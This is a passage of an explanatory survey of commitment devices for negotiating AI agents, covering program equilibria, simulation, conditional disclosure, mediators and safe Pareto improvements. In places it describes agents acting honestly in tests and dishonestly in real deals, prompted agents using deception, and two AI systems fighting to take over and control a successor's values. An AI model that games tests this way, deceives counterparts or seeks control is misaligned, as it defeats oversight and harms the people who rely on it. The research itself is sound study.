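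Amador and colleagues also exclude rewards and charges that depend on the choice, though a company could use these with a human buyer. Their saver is always biased towards spending too much, even in the version where the strength of the temptation is uncertain. A principal may not know whether its agent is too eager to settle, too stubborn, or neither, and a price ceiling doesn't correct stubbornness. A negotiation also has many rounds, and what the agent learns in one usually still matters in the next. Halac and Yared have extended the saving model to information that persists between periods, using government budgets as their example.

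### Conceding on a schedule

Designers of automated negotiators often set rigidity by the clock. The agent starts from a favourable price and moves towards its limit as the deadline approaches. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, give a common formula, which they trace to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998). For a buyer's agent, it is

p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min)t^(1/e),

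where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, p_min is the opening offer and p_max is the limit. The exponent controls the timing. When e is below 1, the agent barely moves until late, a style called "Boulware" after a General Electric executive who was known for making unions a single firm offer. When e is above 1, it makes most of its concessions early and is called a "conceder". (Shah and colleagues attach these two names the other way round, which does not fit the formula.) This is what a buyer's agent would offer for the machine if it started at 100 and had a limit of 180:

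| Time used | Late (e = 0.2) | Steady (e = 1) | Early (e = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 120 | 161 |
| 50% | 103 | 140 | 170 |
| 90% | 147 | 172 | 178 |
| 100% | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Suppose the seller's agent mirrors the buyer's, starting at 200 and coming down to 120. Two agents that concede early agree on 150 after about 10% of the available time, and two that concede late agree on the same price after 91%. But if the buyer concedes late and the seller early, they settle at about 124 after 78% of the time. Each party therefore has a reason to concede late, though both would save time if they both conceded early. The delay may be harmless if the agents finish in seconds. It is riskier if they have only ten rounds, because two late conceders are still almost 6 apart after the ninth, and one lost message could prevent the sale.

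A fixed schedule of this kind responds only to time, so a counterpart that knows it can simply wait, just as Coase's buyers wait for the price to fall. The seller's agent should therefore keep its schedule private, and probably its deadline too, unless it can prove that it will stop at a price worth accepting now. Coming down gradually may also hurt the agent's reputation. In Abreu and Gul's model, a small concession reveals that a party is flexible, which gives away the advantage of seeming obstinate. Gradual concessions make more sense if the counterpart thinks some rigid agents follow schedules instead of never moving.

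A single exponent also cannot make an agent hold firm at first, concede in the middle and then hold firm again. Shah and colleagues describe such patterns, including those they measured in language models, with the curve d + b tanh(ax − c), where x is the round. Here d is the midpoint of the agent's offers, b is half the total distance it will move, a sets how abruptly it moves, and c shifts the concessions earlier or later. A designer could use the same curve to build a schedule. With d = 140, b = 20, a = 0.66 and c = 3.3, a buyer's agent would stay close to 120 for the first few rounds, make most of its concessions around the fifth, and then hold just under 160.

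## Writing a commitment that depends on the other agent's program

A concession schedule depends only on time, and the seller's rule about offers above 140 depends only on the offers. If agents can read each other's code, a rule can also depend on the counterpart's program. The seller could then commit its agent to deal honestly with any buyer's agent whose code commits it to do the same.

A commitment that depends on the other agent's program is most useful when both parties are tempted to cheat. Suppose the agents have agreed on a price for the machine and must carry out the deal at the same time. The seller can send the machine in good order or hide a worn part, and the buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint and hold back some of the money. Cooperating means keeping the bargain. In each pair of payoffs, the seller's comes first.

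| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both agents defect and get 1. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes, no one-sided commitment leads them to cooperate in this game.

### The program game

In a program game, each principal submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the principals get the payoffs in the table. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

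Two obvious programs do badly. The first predicts its counterpart's action and chooses the best response, which in this game is always to defect. The second begins by running its counterpart's program to see what it will do, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that if both programs begin this way, neither ever finishes.

### Three ways to write the condition

The simplest program that works cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

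```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both principals submit this program, each gets 3. A principal that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium. The idea dates back at least to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The approach is fragile because renaming one variable in either copy makes both programs defect, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Agents that two companies wrote separately would almost never pass the test.

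A second design looks at what the other program will do:

```
search all proofs of up to k characters
if one proves "the other program cooperates with me":
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In 2014, Bárász and colleagues had published a version with no limit on proof length. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

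It is harder to see what DUPOC does when it meets its own copy. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it finds the same kind of proof. One might expect both searches to go round in circles and fail. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows that they succeed:

1. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy".
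2. If P has a proof, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Since this follows from the code, the proof system can itself prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement.
4. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

These steps ignore the limit k on proof length, but Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works when k is large enough. A principal that submits some other program against DUPOC gets 3 if that program provably cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't, so two copies of DUPOC are in equilibrium.

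CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, looks friendlier because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is too long to find. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. But two copies of CUPOD with high limits also defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof that they will.

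Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. They used this symmetry to prove that the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, it must be the one that defects, while CUPOD cooperates. A principal that gave its agent the benefit-of-the-doubt rule would get 0.

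A third design, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, needs no proofs:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one
    do whatever it does
```

When this program meets its copy, it may simulate the copy, which may simulate the first program, and so on. Each step has a chance ε of ending the chain in cooperation, and every program further up then copies that choice. With ε at 1%, a chain takes 100 runs on average.

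A principal could try to exploit the small chance of unconditional cooperation by submitting a program that always defects. It would get 5 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is 1.04 when ε is 1%, and it stays below the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. A program that defects only occasionally can get slightly more than 3 even when ε is below one half. At ε = 0.4, for example, one that cooperates five times in six would get about 3.02. Ruling out every such program requires an ε of at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for cheating a cooperator, which raises the limit to two thirds. These limits should not matter much to a designer, since the only drawback of a smaller ε is more computing time.

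### Whether different designs recognise each other

Agents from different companies may use different designs. Oesterheld shows that DUPOC and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program copies whatever DUPOC does, so DUPOC is in much the same position as when it meets its own copy, and Löb's theorem applies again. Two other proof-based designs cooperate with both of these programs and with each other. The exact-copy program defects against all four, and they defect against it.

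PrudentBot, one of the further designs, is meant to take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone, so it cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would probably defect against a defector. The simulating program with ε at 1% defects against a defector 99% of the time. If PrudentBot requires a probability of at least 99%, the two cooperate. If it requires 99.5%, PrudentBot defects, and the simulating program nearly always does too. Two companies could each choose a good design and still fail to cooperate because their settings differed slightly.

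A cooperative program can also be too hard to verify. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It would cooperate with DUPOC. But to cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that the other program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit. If it doesn't, DUPOC will defect against a program that cooperates with it.

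Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. This is a serious problem for agents built on language models. Simulation is more practical because it only requires running the other program, although the other side still has to make that possible.

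### Three or more agents

The simulating program can start an ever-growing number of simulations when there are more than two agents. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, or 1.98 at ε = 1%.

Simulating one randomly chosen counterpart avoids the explosion, but the program may be unable to tell whom to punish. Suppose a buyer deals with two suppliers. The buyer's agent simulates the first supplier's agent and sees it defect. That agent may have defected only because it simulated the second supplier's agent and saw that one defect, so if the buyer's agent punishes the first supplier, it may be punishing the wrong one.

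Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence assigns each program a step number. At step zero a program acts immediately, and at any later step it simulates all the programs at earlier steps, so the process must end. The simulations also give each program a history of what everyone did, much as in a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that exact-copy programs can. A public source of randomness might be enough if all the agents agree to use it.

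### Equilibria with unequal shares

Two players whose programs can reliably cooperate may still disagree about how to divide the gains. Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games covers any outcome that the players can produce by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising. Such an outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others acted to minimise its payoff.

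In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Suppose the seller's program always cooperates with one particular buyer program, which cooperates only half the time. The seller then gets 1.5 on average and the buyer gets 4. If each program defects against any program other than the expected one, a principal that changes its program gets at most 1, so the seller does better by accepting this one-sided arrangement. Equal cooperation and mutual defection are also equilibria.

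In the sale of the machine, every price from 100 to 200 is still an equilibrium outcome, as it was without programs, and incompatible demands can still prevent a sale. Suppose the seller's agent trades only if it can prove that the buyer's agent will pay 180, and the buyer's agent trades only if it can prove that the seller's agent will accept 120. Neither proof succeeds, so there is no sale, even though each agent can read the other's code perfectly. Conditional programs can remove the fear of being cheated, but the principals still need a way to choose a price, or at least a rule for renegotiating when their programs make incompatible demands.

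### When only one side can check

In practice, only one party may be able to simulate the other's agent. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and Bobble, a company that offers an AI to manage them. If the AI is honest, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank.

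Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run Bobble in a closed test environment and learn exactly what it will do. In one equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Trusting it without checking would lose Alice $7,000 on average, the same as the price of the check, so she is willing to do either. She checks five times in six, so a cheating Bobble gets $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is the same as it earns by being honest. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both gained nothing before.

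Cheaper checks make Bobble cheat less often without making Alice check more often. If the check cost $1,000, Alice would still check five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. There is also a bad equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always cheats and Alice walks away without checking.

But being able to simulate a counterpart can be a disadvantage in bargaining. Suppose the buyer's agent in a game of Chicken always simulates the seller's agent and then makes its best response. The seller can submit an agent that holds at 180, knowing that the buyer's agent will yield. The buyer gains 20, compared with 32 on average when both agents choose without simulating each other and hold 60% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can hurt the party that uses it even when it is free and voluntary, but they assume that this party always makes its best response. A buyer's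 agent with a known rule for refusing unfair demands would be harder to exploit.

Simulation can also leave both parties worse off. In another of their examples, two people can start a profitable business together, after which one of them protects the money with a password. If the other can simulate the password holder, he can learn the password and steal the money. The password holder foresees this and refuses to start the business. Similarly, a buyer might refuse to show its agent's code because the code may contain its reservation price.

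The method also requires that the simulated agent cannot tell a test from a real deal, and that the program tested is the one that later runs. Otherwise, a company could show a harmless program and use a different one.

### Disclosing a limit on condition

A buyer that would pay up to 160 may be willing to reveal that limit to a seller that would split the gain, but not to one that would then ask for 159. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs that can decide whether to disclose private information based on the other agent's program. Each program discloses its information only if the other will also disclose and then carry out the planned deal. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other program.

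In an example adapted from research on war, one country offers to divide a disputed territory, and the other can accept or fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong and where its defences have a weak point. If it could prove its strength, it might get a better offer and avoid a war. But inspectors assessing the army would also discover the weak point, which the first country could then attack. The second country therefore keeps its strength secret, and the two may fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Conditional disclosure solves this problem because the second country reveals its strength only to a program that will not exploit the weak point.

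Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting as well. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes outcomes in which the players never waste a possible gain.

This could be worth a lot to the seller who had no use for an item and did not know the buyer's value. A firm price of 50 brought that seller 25 on average and the buyer 12.50. If the buyer's agent disclosed its value on condition that they split the gain equally, every sale would go through and each party would gain 25 on average, so the seller would lose nothing by agreeing. But the seller could also insist on three quarters of the gain, which would bring it 37.50 and leave the buyer with 12.50, so the parties would again have to negotiate the split.

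The result requires that no disclosure can be false. But a buyer could tell its own agent that the limit is 130 when it is really 160, and the agent would then honestly disclose the wrong figure. Conditional disclosure should therefore work better for facts that someone can verify independently, such as a supplier's costs or the condition of a machine.

It is also difficult to show another agent a strategy's code without revealing the secrets the strategy uses. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code and the secrets in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other fully inside a secure box and report only the actions and disclosures their programs allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside.

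They also build a program that uses simulation to disclose information conditionally, without requiring the other agent's program to be an exact copy of it. The program occasionally discloses and cooperates unconditionally so that the simulations end, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. They stress that no present AI system or human institution is as transparent or as able to commit as their model assumes.

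### Seeing only part of the program

A company may let others test its agent but keep the code secret, or reveal only which model the agent runs on. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to such cases. In their version, each program receives a probability for each program the other side might have submitted, instead of the submitted program itself.

They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, partial information about the programs leaves the pure equilibrium outcomes the same as in the game without programs. Pure equilibria are those in which neither player chooses its program at random. Suppose a seller lets the buyer test its agent on fifty sample deals. If the agent can recognise that the real deal is not one of them, the seller can make it honest in the tests and dishonest afterwards, so the buyer learns nothing useful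 about the real deal from the tests.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The programs included DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code that state and prove the outcomes, and a proof checker verified all of it. In two pairings the outcome depends on the open question about proof length, so the main results assume that proofs that a search failed are too long to find.

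With full transparency, the game had three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperated in the first group, both cooperated 11 times in 18 in the second, and both always defected in the third. The always-cooperating equilibria all required each player to submit DUPOC at least one time in nine. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. From every random starting mixture, the population ended up cooperating fully.

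They next varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about the other program, to 1, where it knows exactly which of the eight programs it faces. They also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with a caution level of 80% cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that the other program is one it would cooperate with.

At this caution level, with signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed to be only 50% sure, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 with signals based on code similarity. When they needed to be certain, only full transparency was enough. Below these thresholds most populations defected, though in a few narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without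 settling.

More transparency therefore allowed more cooperation, but these thresholds should not be applied directly to commercial agents. Both players knew the full list of eight programs, while a real counterpart could submit one that isn't on the list. None of the programs bargained over how to divide a surplus. If proofs of a failed search are short enough to find, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

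### Language models that read and write programs

An agent built on a language model could read a counterpart's code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models do this. A model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated.

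The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Smaller models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40% to 80%. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict. Models have improved a great deal since this test, so current agents would probably score higher.

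Even 88% accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose the buyer's agent cooperates whenever it judges the seller's program to be cooperative, and is wrong 12% of the time in either direction. A seller's program that cooperates gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, while one that defects gets 1 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.48. The seller therefore still does better by cooperating, provided the mistakes are accidental. A seller that knew how the model evaluated code could write a program that the model would misjudge much more often.

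Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs against each other, using the open-weight model Kimi K2. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten rounds, and in each round their programs played a ten-move game. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid.

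The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only type to use feints regularly, but they did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

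The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted between rounds, and their programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler and closer to tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. The experiment gives only weak evidence about a single large deal, where conditional programs would be most valuable.

### Contracts and mediators

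Two agents can also make their commitments conditional without reading each other's code by delegating to a mediator, a trusted third party with a public rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If the other stays out, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating, and it needs to understand only the mediator's rule.

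A contract could instead change the payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. If an agent that defects must pay the other 2.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also brings 2.5, which is more than the 1 each agent gets when both defect and their payments cancel out.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such arrangements across four games in which players have an incentive to defect. It tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to maximise its own points. In the mediation and contract versions, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use. In the reputation versions, they changed partners every round and saw records of their partners' past actions. The table shows average payoffs on a scale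 where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models replaced less successful ones.

| Arrangement | All six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 23% | not tested |
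| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller reputation system can all support cooperation in equilibrium, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium under each of them. Their effects differed greatly in practice, and giving models more information about a partner's history made them cooperate slightly less. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

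The experiment did not include programs that read each other, so it cannot show whether contracts work better than conditional code. It does suggest that a single clear rule helps agents of unequal ability. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts in the middle column. The models nearly always accepted the winning contract, and choosing what to do after that required the simplest reasoning.

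## Agreeing on a fallback in case commitments clash

A contract or a readable program can stop two agents from cheating each other, but the agents can still demand incompatible prices. Suppose the seller's agent won't accept less than 180 and the buyer's agent won't pay more than 120. The parties have already spent so much on the deal that they will go to court if it fails, at a cost of 30 each. They may never agree on a price, but both would gain by agreeing in advance to walk away without going to court if their demands clash. Neither would have to change its demand, and a clash would leave each of them with 0 instead of −30.

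In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies the parties started with. More precisely, let p be the pair of programs the agents would otherwise have used, and f(p) the pair they use after the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if each party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p under consideration. A rule that fixed the price at 150 would fail this test, because a seller whose agent would have got 180 would lose 30.

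### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, trusting the delegate to choose better than parliament could. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with an army or with only the country's leader. If just one side raises an army, that side gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both delegates will raise armies. The table gives the payoffs when both sides make the same choice about armies, with Aliceland's first.

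| | Both raise armies | Both send only leaders | What the delegates are told to assume about leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can tell their delegates to send only leaders, but to treat a double demand as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, both leaders now claim the desert without fighting, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing changes in the other three cases.

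The parliaments do not need to know how likely a war was, but they must assume that the delegates ignore any option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail for an agent built on a language model, which may demand the desert more often if it realises that a double demand is really harmless. Bobbesia could then get 0 in a case where both sides would otherwise have refrained and got 1 each.

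Each parliament's instruction also has to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each side submit a program that plays the new game if the other side's program is identical, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. They prove that any safe Pareto improvement can occur in a program equilibrium if each side would get at least its guaranteed minimum without the improvement. Parties that cannot read each other's programs could instead sign a joint contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed.

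Sometimes one side can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first is tempted to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can rule out stealing, which makes guarding unnecessary. But the robots also have to choose between two projects, and ruling out theft might change their choice. The owner therefore adjusts the first robot's goals so that its choice between the projects looks the same as before.

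Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that need only promises the parties can check afterwards, starting with promises not to use certain actions. As DiGiovanni describes their work, the parties can also play a "token game" and use a rule they chose beforehand to settle the real dispute by its result. For example, two companies could let their agents fight a simulated price war and then divide a market according to who won.

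### A renegotiation program line by line

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, put the fallback into the agent's program, so that nobody has to change what a delegate cares about. Each principal takes the program it would have submitted anyway, its default program, and places it inside this one:

```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
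2      clash = what our two default programs would do together
3      if my replacement for clash == its replacement for clash:
4          play my part of the replacement
5      else:
6          play my part of clash
7  else:
8      run my default program against the other program
```

Line 1 checks only that the other program has the same form, so the two default programs may be completely different. Line 2 works out what would happen if the default programs met, which in the machine sale is a demand for 180, a demand for 120 and a court case. (If the default programs would reach a good deal, there is nothing to replace.) Each program also contains a rule that must replace any outcome with one at least as good for both parties. Line 3 compares the two replacements. If both are "walk away without going to court", line 4 does that. If they differ, line 6 leaves the parties with the original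 clash. Line 8 runs the default program against any other kind of program, as though there were no fallback.

In the same paper's example of such a clash, two assistants are arranging a meeting. Each principal gets a payoff of 3 from its favourite time slot, 1 from either the other's favourite or a third slot, and 0 if they don't meet. Each expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own slot but yields to any program that never yields. The best reply is a program that never yields, so both principals submit one and they don't meet. If both programs had named the third slot as the fallback, each principal would have got 1.

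DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by turning its default program into a renegotiation program, as long as it believes that doing so will not provoke the other side. If the counterpart's program does not renegotiate, or names a different replacement, the principal gets what its default program would have got. If the replacements match, it does at least as well.

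### Removing the doomsday device

In the research agenda, DiGiovanni applies renegotiation to two AI systems, A and B, that are negotiating over which values to give a more powerful successor. A's default program demands that A's values make up 50% of the successor's, whatever B does. B's default program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

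In the renegotiating versions, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if the other side refuses its demand and also uses a renegotiation program, each program proposes that both try to take over without any doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the systems fight for control and the device stays off. This is a terrible result, but both prefer it to the device going off.

The threat that supports B's demand for 80% was already useless against this version of A, since A demanded 50% no matter what. B still keeps the device for any counterpart that does not use a renegotiation program. The arrangement would hurt B only if A would otherwise have given in to the device and now refuses because the fallback makes refusal safer. DiGiovanni therefore requires both demands to stay the same whether or not the other program renegotiates.

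### What each party is guaranteed

A program that names a single replacement fails if the other program names a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also describe programs that each list a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both sides picks an outcome from the overlap that the two sides cannot both improve on.

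Their main theorem concerns efficient outcomes, in which neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Under the theorem's assumptions, each party is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 for each principal in the meeting example. It is 20 for each party in the Chicken version of the machine sale, where the price can be 120, 150 or 180. Suppose the seller's program will accept any replacement outcome that gives the buyer at most 20, and the buyer's program will accept any that gives the seller at most 20. The best outcome that both programs accept gives each party 20. They could achieve this by using a random draw after a clash to trade at 150 four times out of ten.

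If the price can be anywhere from 100 to 200, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, because a seller who sells at 100 gains nothing. The theorem then guarantees no more than walking away would. The fallback could still save each party 30 by keeping them out of court, but the sale would not go through.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each party is certain that the other's program will not treat a program that can renegotiate worse than it would treat the default program inside it.
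- Each party is certain that, if it adds the outcomes needed for the guarantee to its set, the other will not remove outcomes from its own set in response. The added outcomes never give the other party more than its own guaranteed minimum, or what it would have got anyway, so it should have no reason to retaliate.
- If a party expects to do equally well with a larger or a smaller set, it chooses the larger one.
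- The parties know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit them independently.

The second assumption explains why the guarantee is no stronger. If the seller's program also accepted outcomes that gave the buyer 40, the buyer might drop less favourable outcomes from its own set to get them.

The agenda also reports a flaw in this program. The program offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general design, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only on certain conditions seems to solve the problem, but the agenda says this still needs to be confirmed formally.

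### Surrogate goals

An agent can also make a clash less harmful by changing what it cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

Suppose a hacker threatens to wipe a company's customer database unless the company's agent pays a ransom. The company could give its agent something else to protect, such as a file of random numbers that is useless to everyone. If the agent cares slightly more about this file than about the database, the hacker does better by threatening the file. When the agent refuses to pay and the hacker carries out the threat, the company loses only the random numbers.

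DiGiovanni states the condition more precisely, in terms of the hacker's loss from carrying out a threat. Suppose the hacker would lose 100 by deleting the file, counting effort and legal risk, and 110 by wiping the database. The agent should then be equally likely to pay either way. If it pays 30% of the time, the hacker's average loss is 70 from threatening the file and 77 from threatening the database, so the hacker chooses the file. The agent doesn't need to start caring about random numbers, as long as it responds to threats in this way.

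The agent's willingness to pay must therefore stay almost exactly the same. If it paid half the time to save the file, the company would attract more threats. If it paid only a tenth of the time, the hacker would go back to threatening the database. The hacker must also believe the agent will behave this way. If the hacker has doubts, a somewhat larger difference between the two costs can still give them enough reason to threaten the file.

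It also matters when the agent adopts the surrogate goal. If it adopts the goal before deciding which demands to refuse, it has something to lose when it decides. If the company chooses which demands to refuse first, knowing that hackers will threaten only random numbers, it may order the agent to refuse everything. Hackers would then have no reason to accept the substitute.

### Why choose the fallback over some other strategy

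In the Demand Game, the improvement is safe compared with one default, in which the delegates play the real game as well as they can. But a parliament could instead send an army that it cannot recall. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will yield to such an army, it can expect 2 from sending one, while the improvement brings it 2, 1 or 0, depending on how the delegates bargain. Oesterheld called this a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements, because showing that a strategy beats the default does not show that it beats every alternative.

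Oesterheld and Conitzer partly answer this when they discuss a player that is the only one able to commit. That player may not be able to count on the others to make their best response, because the others may retaliate against a commitment that forces an unfair result on them. A reputation for resisting coercion is useful, but so is a reputation for accepting safe Pareto improvements, at least between parties that will trade again.

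Renegotiation programs avoid the problem in a different way. They improve on any default program, so nobody has to justify a particular default. If Aliceland prefers to send an army that it cannot recall, it can make that its default and add a fallback for the case where Bobbesia has done the same. But each party still has to judge beforehand whether offering a fallback will change how the other side bargains.

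### Whether a cheaper clash encourages higher demands

A fallback could lead agents to make riskier demands, just as insurance may lead people to take more risks. In the Chicken version of the machine sale, each agent holds 60% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and gains 32 on average. The table shows the average gain when a clash gives each party a fallback payoff instead of nothing.

| Fallback payoff | Average gain if agents still hold 60% of the time | Average gain in the new symmetric equilibrium |
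|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a fallback worth 20, an agent loses nothing by holding when the other holds, and it still gains 30 by holding when the other yields. Both agents therefore hold every time and get 20 each, less than they got without a fallback. A fallback worth 50 would avoid this, but the parties would first have to agree that an equal split is fair, and a safe Pareto improvement is supposed to work without such an agreement.

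A party should therefore check how the other side chose its demand. The agenda proposes two tests. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. The agents that always hold for a fallback of 20 pass the first test if they submit their programs independently, since neither can react to whether the other has joined. They fail the second because they would have held only 60% of the time if they had not expected the fallback.

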